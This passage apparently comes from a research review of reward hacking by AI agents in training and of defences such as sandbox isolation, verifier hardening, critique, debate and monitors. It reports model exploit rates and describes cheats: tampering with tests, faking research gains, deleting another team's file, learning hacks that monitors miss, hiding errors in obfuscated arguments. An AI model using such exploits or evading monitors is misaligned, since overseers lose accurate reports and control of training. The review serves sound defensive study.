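If substitution depends on how much reward honest work earns, hacking should rise when tasks get harder to solve honestly. Thaman tested this with a standard and a hard variant of each task. The hard variants had 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard variants, compared with 12 on the standard ones.

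| Model | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The rate rose for all 13 models. The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be significant on their own, but the overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance. Thaman concludes that training for good behaviour suppresses hacking only while honest solutions remain manageable. SpecBench found smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores in more capable models, which fits this account because honest work is easier for them.

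Thaman describes the available exploits as identical in the two variants. That may not be quite right, because the hard variants also contained more decoys, and decoys are among the files that the benchmark's hardening removes. The figures combine all six kinds of exploit, so they don't show whether the additional hacking was semantic.

Isolation can make honest work harder. Removing internet access takes away documentation as well as leaked fixes, and hiding the tests takes away feedback. When Thaman chained tasks together, exploit rates jumped at chains of five steps, where the agent first has to produce something it can't check. Hidden tests put an agent in a similar position. But in METR's evaluations, o3 hacked far more often where it could see the scoring function, so it isn't clear whether hiding tests raises or lowers exploit rates overall.

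### Cheats that spread after rejection

When several agents work together, one agent's exploit can also reach the others before any training update. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. They could submit correct code anyway, report the test, or write code that produced the wrong answer the test required. The instructions forbade the last option, but no barrier prevented it.

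Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record (34%) cheated too. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid offers two compatible explanations: an accepted cheat looks like permission, and any cheat in the record, accepted or not, shows other agents a method that gets past the test. Agents also cheated more when honest teammates had failed. With six visible failures, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

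In training, then, a zero reward doesn't remove an exploit if other agents can still read how it works. The agents in an Avalon-M1 team, for instance, can read one another's full traces. Warnings reduced cheating in Vaid's experiments with networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. After three rounds, cheating reached 30% if the honest agents stayed silent and 12% if they posted that the test was faulty.

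The habit did not always carry over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

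Vaid's models had fixed weights, so the cheating spread through what the agents read rather than through training. Honest code had no chance of passing, which is the most favourable case for cheating. The experiments don't show what agents would do if honest code could pass too.

### Dispositions as well as barriers

Models differed widely under identical conditions. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, used them in 13.9% of runs. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, because all of the two models' later training differed.

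Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, offers a wider comparison. Its reward hacking test runs 20 models through the same 25 scenarios and measures how often each one cheats. Cheating rates were 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the results, gives 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

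The barriers were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models, though not necessarily from their willingness to cheat. Some may be worse at finding shortcuts or better at recognizing a test. The rates also mix exploits that isolation could stop with others that it couldn't. As Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the rates cover tampering with the scorer, crossing boundaries, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

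A model's tendency to cheat also varies with the setting. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments but did in Gray Swan's. Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Developers can try to change the disposition before reinforcement learning begins. Xiaomi wrote training examples in which the model starts to look for a leaked fix, recognizes the mistake and goes back to the task. *MiMo-V2.6* reports that this improved the model's behaviour but gives no figure for the effect. A policy with a good disposition seldom tries exploits that training could reinforce, so substitution is less likely. But that may not be enough in a large run. A policy that cheated in 0.8% of its rollouts would still produce about 200 cheats in each of Xiaomi's training steps, and training would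 reinforce any that the grader accepted.

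## Where scalable oversight takes over

When isolation can't prevent an exploit, developers have to stop it at the grader. Often a better test is enough. But for some work nobody knows which test to write, because the people or models grading it can't reliably tell good work from bad even when they look closely. Scalable oversight is a family of methods for helping them judge such work.

### Sorting exploits by remedy

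Scalable oversight is for work that the evaluator would often misjudge even after examining it with the time and knowledge available. If an exploit ends once the policy loses access to something, the right remedy is isolation. If the evaluator can recognize the bad work and only has to build that knowledge into the grader, it is better checks.

Only this last kind calls for scalable oversight. Debaters would find nothing wrong with a patch copied from a newer pytest release. They might expose an interpreter that prints "error" for every input, but running a few valid programs would expose it in seconds.

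The lookup table in the Avalon-M1 compiler task is an easy case that needs a better check. Testing on fresh programs exposes the table, and people can identify wrong outputs without help by comparing them with gcc's.

It is harder to tell whether a thin report calls for scalable oversight. In Thaman's customer-support task, one entry with the theme "general" and the summary "Various." is obviously bad, so a stricter rule would catch it. Suppose the policy instead invents ten plausible themes and says that 30% of the tickets complain about late refunds. If the true share is 5%, a grader that reads 100 random tickets will find about five such complaints instead of 30, so it can still catch the false figure. But counting complaints can't show whether the ten themes are the ones that matter to the company. Someone would need to know the tickets well to judge that, and there are too many to read.

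For the research result, suppose an agent reports a new training method that beats the old one by 2 percentage points. The code runs and the figures reproduce, but the agent tried 50 settings for the new method and one for the old, and picked the best setting by its score on the test data. If the settings make no difference and each score varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 50 will be about 2.2 points above average by luck alone. A grader that recomputes the figures would confirm them, and one using a rubric that requires a comparison with the old method would give full marks.

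A statistician with the logs might notice in minutes that the two methods got different numbers of runs, and could then write a rule requiring the same number for both. A hurried reviewer, or a judge model that reads only the report, might miss it. Whether the exploit comes down to a missing check or to a judgment the evaluator can't reliably make alone therefore depends on the evaluator as well as on the exploit.

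### How far isolation and better checks go

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured the effects of isolation and of repaired checks one after the other. Their automatic procedure has four steps:

1. A program runs the reference solution, notes which files change, and uses them to decide what to copy into a fresh sandbox for grading.
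2. A "hacker" model reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task.
3. A "fixer" model patches the verifier, the agent's environment or the list of copied files.
4. The patch takes effect only if a reviewer finds that the task is unchanged, known honest solutions still pass, and a model starting afresh can still solve the task.

The last three steps repeat for up to 15 rounds. GPT-5.6 Luna hardened 102 command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, and stronger models then attacked them. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

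| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original | After separate grading | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with published exploits as hints | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separate grading stopped more than half of the unhinted attacks, but almost none of those by an attacker who could read the verifier. Such an attacker can write files that the grader will accept, so it doesn't have to tamper with the grader. A policy in training normally can't read the verifier's code, but it can learn some of the code's weaknesses from thousands of scored attempts.

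Repeated repair matters because each fix changes what the next attack has to get around. On a task to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, the separate sandbox still received the whole project folder, so an agent could replace the real tests with its own. The fixer restricted the transfer to the one file that needed changing. Later attacks disabled a comparison function that the new tests relied on, or made up answers for the test cases, and each led to another repair. Opus 5 had the verifier's code but failed in all three attempts to exploit the final version. It succeeded in all three attempts against a version that the fixer had repaired only once, using attacks collected in advance.

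The weaker model needed the head start of seeing the verifier's code. When Zeng and colleagues hid the code from the hacker, Opus 5's final success rate with access to that code was 91.2% instead of 63.1%. Removing the safeguards in the fourth step lowered the rate to 57.5%, but honest solutions then succeeded only 71.2% of the time, so many of those repairs had broken the task.

The remaining 63.1% isn't an estimate of how many exploits need scalable oversight. The rate was still falling between the tenth round (67.0%) and the fifteenth, so some of the remaining faults are probably ordinary ones that the hacker hadn't found yet. The procedure also relies on a judge model to identify hacks, so it can't repair an exploit that the judge mistakes for honest work.

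### Critique by a helper model

The simplest form of scalable oversight is a second model that looks for faults and describes them. It relies on faults usually being much easier to confirm than to find. In the tuning example, the second model reads the report, the code and the logs, and writes that the new method had 50 runs and the old method had one. The evaluator confirms this by counting the runs in the log, and withholds the reward.

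In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) studied critiques of code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs, then rated critiques partly on whether they caught the inserted bug and whether they reported bugs that didn't exist. OpenAI reports that for naturally occurring bugs, trainers preferred critiques from its specialized model, CriticGPT, to ChatGPT's in 63% of cases. Searching harder for problems makes a critique more complete, but also more likely to include invented ones.

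*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model assign rewards. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the solver argued for its answer and no critic replied.

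The critic raised the judge's macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of five model pairs and made no difference for the other two. Where it helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. False acceptances matter most here because they reward exploits.

Elasky and colleagues trace the difference between the pairs to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked the solution much less often after receiving the critic's claims. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could measure both conditions before relying on a critic.

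OpenAI already uses a critic at scale. According to Trębacz and colleagues, its code reviewer reads every internal change, and over 80% of developers' reactions to it are positive. That figure doesn't account for faults the reviewer missed.

A critique can help train a model without being turned into a score. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model comments on a strong model's answers. The strong model then uses those comments to act as a teacher for a copy of itself that can't see them. The weak model never has to supply a correct answer or a verdict, so the policy has no score to push up, though bad advice could still teach it bad behavior.

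### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than either decides who is right. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe how this could work for a large code change:

1. One model writes the change, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
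2. The author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The critic disputes one step, in which the function calls a library.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the production system uses a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up a version number, without understanding the rest of the change. In the tuning example, the author might claim in response to the critic that the new method won under nearly every setting. The critic replies that it won under only 26 of the 50, which the judge can check by reading one column of results.

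Debate has theoretical backing. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes the 2018 result as showing that optimal debaters can lead a judge with limited computing time to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The result assumes that the debaters play perfectly and that the judge gets the final narrow question right.

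Until recently, most experiments used debate only to evaluate answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to set the rewards in RLAIF, a form of reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies them. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The model being trained played both the solver and the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The team had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

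| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic, whereas with the judge alone, the solver learned to manipulate the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Staying near the peak is valuable for work without an answer key, because developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

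The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Limits of up to 150 words worked, but they keep a critic from explaining a complicated error properly. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions didn't help, because its reward depended on winning.

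A rebuttal by the solver made little difference with the ordinary judge, and Elasky and colleagues also found that rebuttals added nothing. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic made unsupported claims and invented quotations, which the judge often accepted. A rebuttal then brought accuracy almost back to the ordinary judge's level.

Maths is a favourable test because each problem has one correct answer. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, whichever side that was. The critic improved only slowly, although a critic trained to give its own verdicts learned to classify solutions accurately. A model that can detect a wrong solution may therefore still fail to convince a judge that it is wrong.

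Debate gives people a modest advantage too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, showed them a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and asked again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one side, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The gain from debate is large, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a training reward based on these verdicts would still be very noisy. Weighted voting among several people did better, reaching 65.3%.

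Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. Discussion among several AI judges didn't reliably help either. When the judges on a panel were all alike, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true on mixed panels, which is a reason to combine judges with different weaknesses.

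People also tend to defer to a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told evaluators that a model was usually but not always correct, and found no overall benefit from simple oversight protocols. In one of their two studies, though, seeing arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong. They also reanalysed earlier, more hopeful results and concluded that these probably depended on people knowing things the models didn't. That advantage will shrink as models improve.

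### Task decomposition

An evaluator who can't judge a whole piece of work may still be able to judge its parts. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei developed this idea in 2018 as iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with help from models that answer smaller ones. Recursive reward modeling, from the same year, uses models to help people evaluate the next model's work.

For the tuning example, the evaluator would split "Is the new method better?" into smaller questions: whether the figures reproduce, whether both methods used the same data and got the same number of trial runs, and whether the agent used the test data to choose the settings. Separate helpers answer these from the logs, and the evaluator combines the answers. The evaluator finds the flaw only if somebody asks about trial runs or test data, because the other checks all pass.

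*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current protocols assume a person can judge each part correctly. In research, some parts still depend on judgments that experts disagree about, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. Splitting up the task still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but errors in different parts may be related. Suppose a conclusion fails only if four supporting results are all wrong, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The conclusion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing if the errors are independent, but a 10% chance if they all come from one shared faulty assumption.

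The closest thing to a large test on rewards is in *The Verification Horizon*, where an evaluator agent graded whole software projects both by checklist and with an overall score. Under the agent's final instructions, the overall score correlated at 0.60 with the results of the original project's tests, and the share of checklist items passed correlated at 0.56. Under an earlier version of the instructions, the checklist did better, at 0.62 against 0.53. So the experiment doesn't settle whether adding up the parts is better than judging the whole.

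Even the strongest evaluator, Claude Opus 4.7, passed projects whose average test score was only 0.615 out of 1. To be useful in reinforcement learning, an evaluator also has to rank attempts at the same task correctly. For pairs of attempts with different test scores, the share that Opus 4.7 ranked correctly exceeded the share it ranked wrongly by 58 percentage points. These rankings are accurate enough to be useful, but a policy could still learn a good deal of wrong behavior from the errors.

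Sometimes no single expert can judge a question, but several can each rule out an answer from their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial judgments, called complementary labels, to estimate how often an AI system is right. Suppose each question has $K$ options and an expert rules out one of the wrong ones, each with equal probability. If the system chooses the excluded option on a share $q$ of questions, its accuracy is

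$$1 - (K-1)\,q.$$

With five options and $q = 5\%$, the accuracy is 80%. This works well for measuring average performance, but it is a weak reward for single answers because the expert who happens to be checking will miss most wrong ones.

### Obfuscated arguments

Decomposition also lets a dishonest model hide an error. In a debate that repeatedly splits a claim into smaller ones, a dishonest debater can divide an easy question into parts so difficult that nobody can find the false one. The opponent may know that the argument contains an error but can't locate it, so the judge has no reason to reject the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit Beth Barnes with describing this problem in 2020 and note that it arose naturally in experiments. Training might therefore produce it even if nobody intends it.

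In the tuning example, the agent could spread its choice of settings over thousands of lines of code that also clean the data and restart failed runs. Each line would have a plausible purpose. A critic might think the gain is suspiciously large but still be unable to find the lines responsible.

One reply is doubly-efficient debate, which makes the author write out a complete argument that a person could check at every step. An honest debater can then win without much more computing power than a dishonest one. The drawback is the length of the argument. For a code change, the author would have to document how and why every piece works. That gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that the judge has to examine only one narrow point.

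In prover-estimator debate, the newer reply by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the estimator no longer has to find the error in the prover's argument. The prover splits its claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates how probable each one is. The prover then picks an estimate and argues that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither side can find the flaw, the prover can't show that any particular estimate is wrong, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can do this on average with computation comparable to the prover's.

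The protocol also rejects some good arguments. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 subclaims to all be true, and they are. A cautious estimator gives each a probability of 99%. The prover can hardly show that 99% is unreasonable for any one of them, but if the subclaims are independent, the conclusion has a probability of only $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. If the conclusion needed only 60 of them to hold, the same caution would make almost no difference.

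Honest provers can therefore count on winning only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. (They corrected the definition in July 2026, after three of them found an error in the main theorem.) For code, stability means having enough tests that doubts about any one of them don't matter much. For the research result, it means repeating the comparison on other data and with other settings. This seems reasonable to demand of research anyway, although some correct mathematical arguments depend on every step.

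The guarantee also applies to ideal players who have reached the point where neither can do better by changing strategy. Real training may stop well short of that point, and a human judge can still get the final subclaim wrong.

### Prover-verifier training

Another approach is to train a model to write work that a weaker model can check. It goes back to a 2021 paper by Anil and colleagues, and Kirchner and colleagues applied it to school maths in 2024. A prover writes solutions, and a smaller verifier estimates whether each one is correct. Sometimes the prover is instead trained to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. The verifier learns from these, so after several rounds it gives high scores only to arguments it can check.

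Let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's score, from 0 to 1, for solution $z$ to problem $x$. The prover's work is checkable if some verifier is both complete and sound. A complete verifier gives $v = 1$ whenever the prover's answer is right. A sound verifier gives $v = 0$ to every solution with a wrong answer, including any that an adversary might write, so it never makes what earlier sections called a false acceptance.

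Training a model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) recount that Kirchner and colleagues' model solved 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee instead train one model to solve problems and use a second to translate its solutions into a checkable form without changing the answer. In their test, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a single model trained by the older method to do both jobs. They suggest that the older method may also have done badly because its model had no chance to reason before writing the proof. The translations became shorter and better organized, but nobody measured whether people could check them more easily.

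In the tuning example, a prover trained like this would learn to show the verifier a table of every run, because a bare claim of a 2-point gain wouldn't persuade it. But this training requires known correct answers. Kim and Lee trained the verifier on maths problems with an answer key, and gave the key to the deceptive translator so that it could avoid the correct answer. Open research questions have no answer key, so developers could instead train on studies with known or deliberately planted faults. They would then have to hope that the habit of writing checkable reports carries over to open questions.

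### Monitors during training

Qwen's behaviour monitor penalized suspected hacks during training, and a monitor can also discard them. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested monitors in three environments, using a policy with 4 billion parameters. The first environment had a mechanical exploit, in which the policy could overwrite the function that tests its code. The other two had semantic exploits. A medical chat environment gave partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion, and a biography task rewarded detail so heavily that inventing facts increased the reward.

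The monitors were LLM judges and probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activity. A simple penalty whenever the monitor raised an alarm failed in most runs of the coding task. The policy learned to produce hacks that the monitor missed. Baker and colleagues (2025) had already found that training against a monitor can teach a policy to hide its reasoning.

Monitors' accuracy before training poorly predicted which ones would work. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors whose verdicts were correct except for errors introduced at random. Those with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate. A policy can't learn to exploit random errors the way it can exploit a judge's biases.

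Even an imperfect monitor can be enough, as the arithmetic for the 90% monitor shows. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and being flagged by the monitor subtracts 3. A hack therefore earns 3.5 when the monitor misses it and 0.5 when the monitor catches it, for an average of $0.1 \times 3.5 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.8$. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time and triggers a false alarm 10% of the time, so it earns about $0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$ on average. This is more than a hack earns, provided the monitor stays this accurate.

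Easier problems raise the reward for honest work, and they reduced hacking even without a monitor. All the unmonitored runs on the hardest problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of those on the easiest. Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a more capable judge and a lower threshold for raising an alarm. In the medical chat, this cut the rate of hacking by 23.2 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, and didn't reduce performance. In the biography task, it eliminated hacking. The improved probe did nearly as well as the judge in the medical chat but achieved little in the biography task.

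These experiments are closer to better checks than to scalable oversight, because the judges were far larger than the policy and could often recognize an invented fact or a bad diagnosis without help. A developer training its most capable model has no larger judge to use. Wong and colleagues also caution that monitoring doesn't replace careful environment design.

### Users as verifiers

Users can also judge the work they asked for. The Qwen team evaluates graders on scalability, faithfulness and robustness, and argues that users are faithful and fairly robust because they judge by whether the result is useful to them.

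For its training on engineers' feedback, the team had a model label each reply in about 125,000 coding sessions as approval, complaint or neither, and separately record whether each complaint was fair. The team decided against training a reward model on these labels because it expected a stronger policy to exploit the gap between such a model and what users want.

Instead, the team trained directly on the labelled stretches of each session, making the assistant's behaviour before an approval more likely and its behaviour before a complaint less likely. The model scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 28.1% on an internal benchmark, compared with 14.8%. Leaving out the stretches that drew complaints lowered the model's average on three benchmarks from 41.8% to 37.2%, presumably because much of the work in those stretches was sound.

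Because the training uses old sessions, the policy can't try out tricks on the engineers thousands of times. This prevents some reward hacking, but it also limits what users can correct. An engineer who hasn't noticed a fault will often move on to the next request, and a user who believes the 2-point gain is real would do the same. User feedback therefore can't replace critique or debate for work whose faults are hard to see.

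### A division of labour or a continuum?

On one view, the work divides cleanly between environment engineers, who seal leaks and repair tests, and oversight researchers, who take the cases in which the evaluator needs help. The two jobs require different skills. Isolation can give firm guarantees about access, while debate and critique only make a correct verdict more likely. A developer who sends every exploit to an oversight team would use expensive judgment on problems that a network rule or fresh test inputs could solve.

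On the other view, both groups are repairing the same grader, and there is no sharp line between the two kinds of work. The hardening experiment supports this. When Zeng and colleagues kept the fixer from changing which files reached the grading sandbox, Opus 5's success rate without hints ended at 24.2% instead of 12.1%. The best repairs combined tighter boundaries with better checks, and deciding whether a repair had changed the task required judgment. Debate training worked only after Kenton and colleagues added a word limit, which is ordinary environment engineering.

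The remedy for an exploit can also change. Once a critic has discovered the unequal tuning, engineers can require equal numbers of runs and count them in a log outside the sandbox. This replaces a hard judgment with a simple check that depends on isolation. The policy may then find a less obvious way to favour its own method, such as choosing data that happens to suit it, and somebody has to notice that too.

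The clean division is the better guide for handling a particular exploit because it helps developers find the easiest remedy that works. But dividing staff the same way is risky. Engineers who see only test results won't know which passing work is wrong, and oversight researchers won't know they could have settled a question by checking the log if all they see is finished reports.
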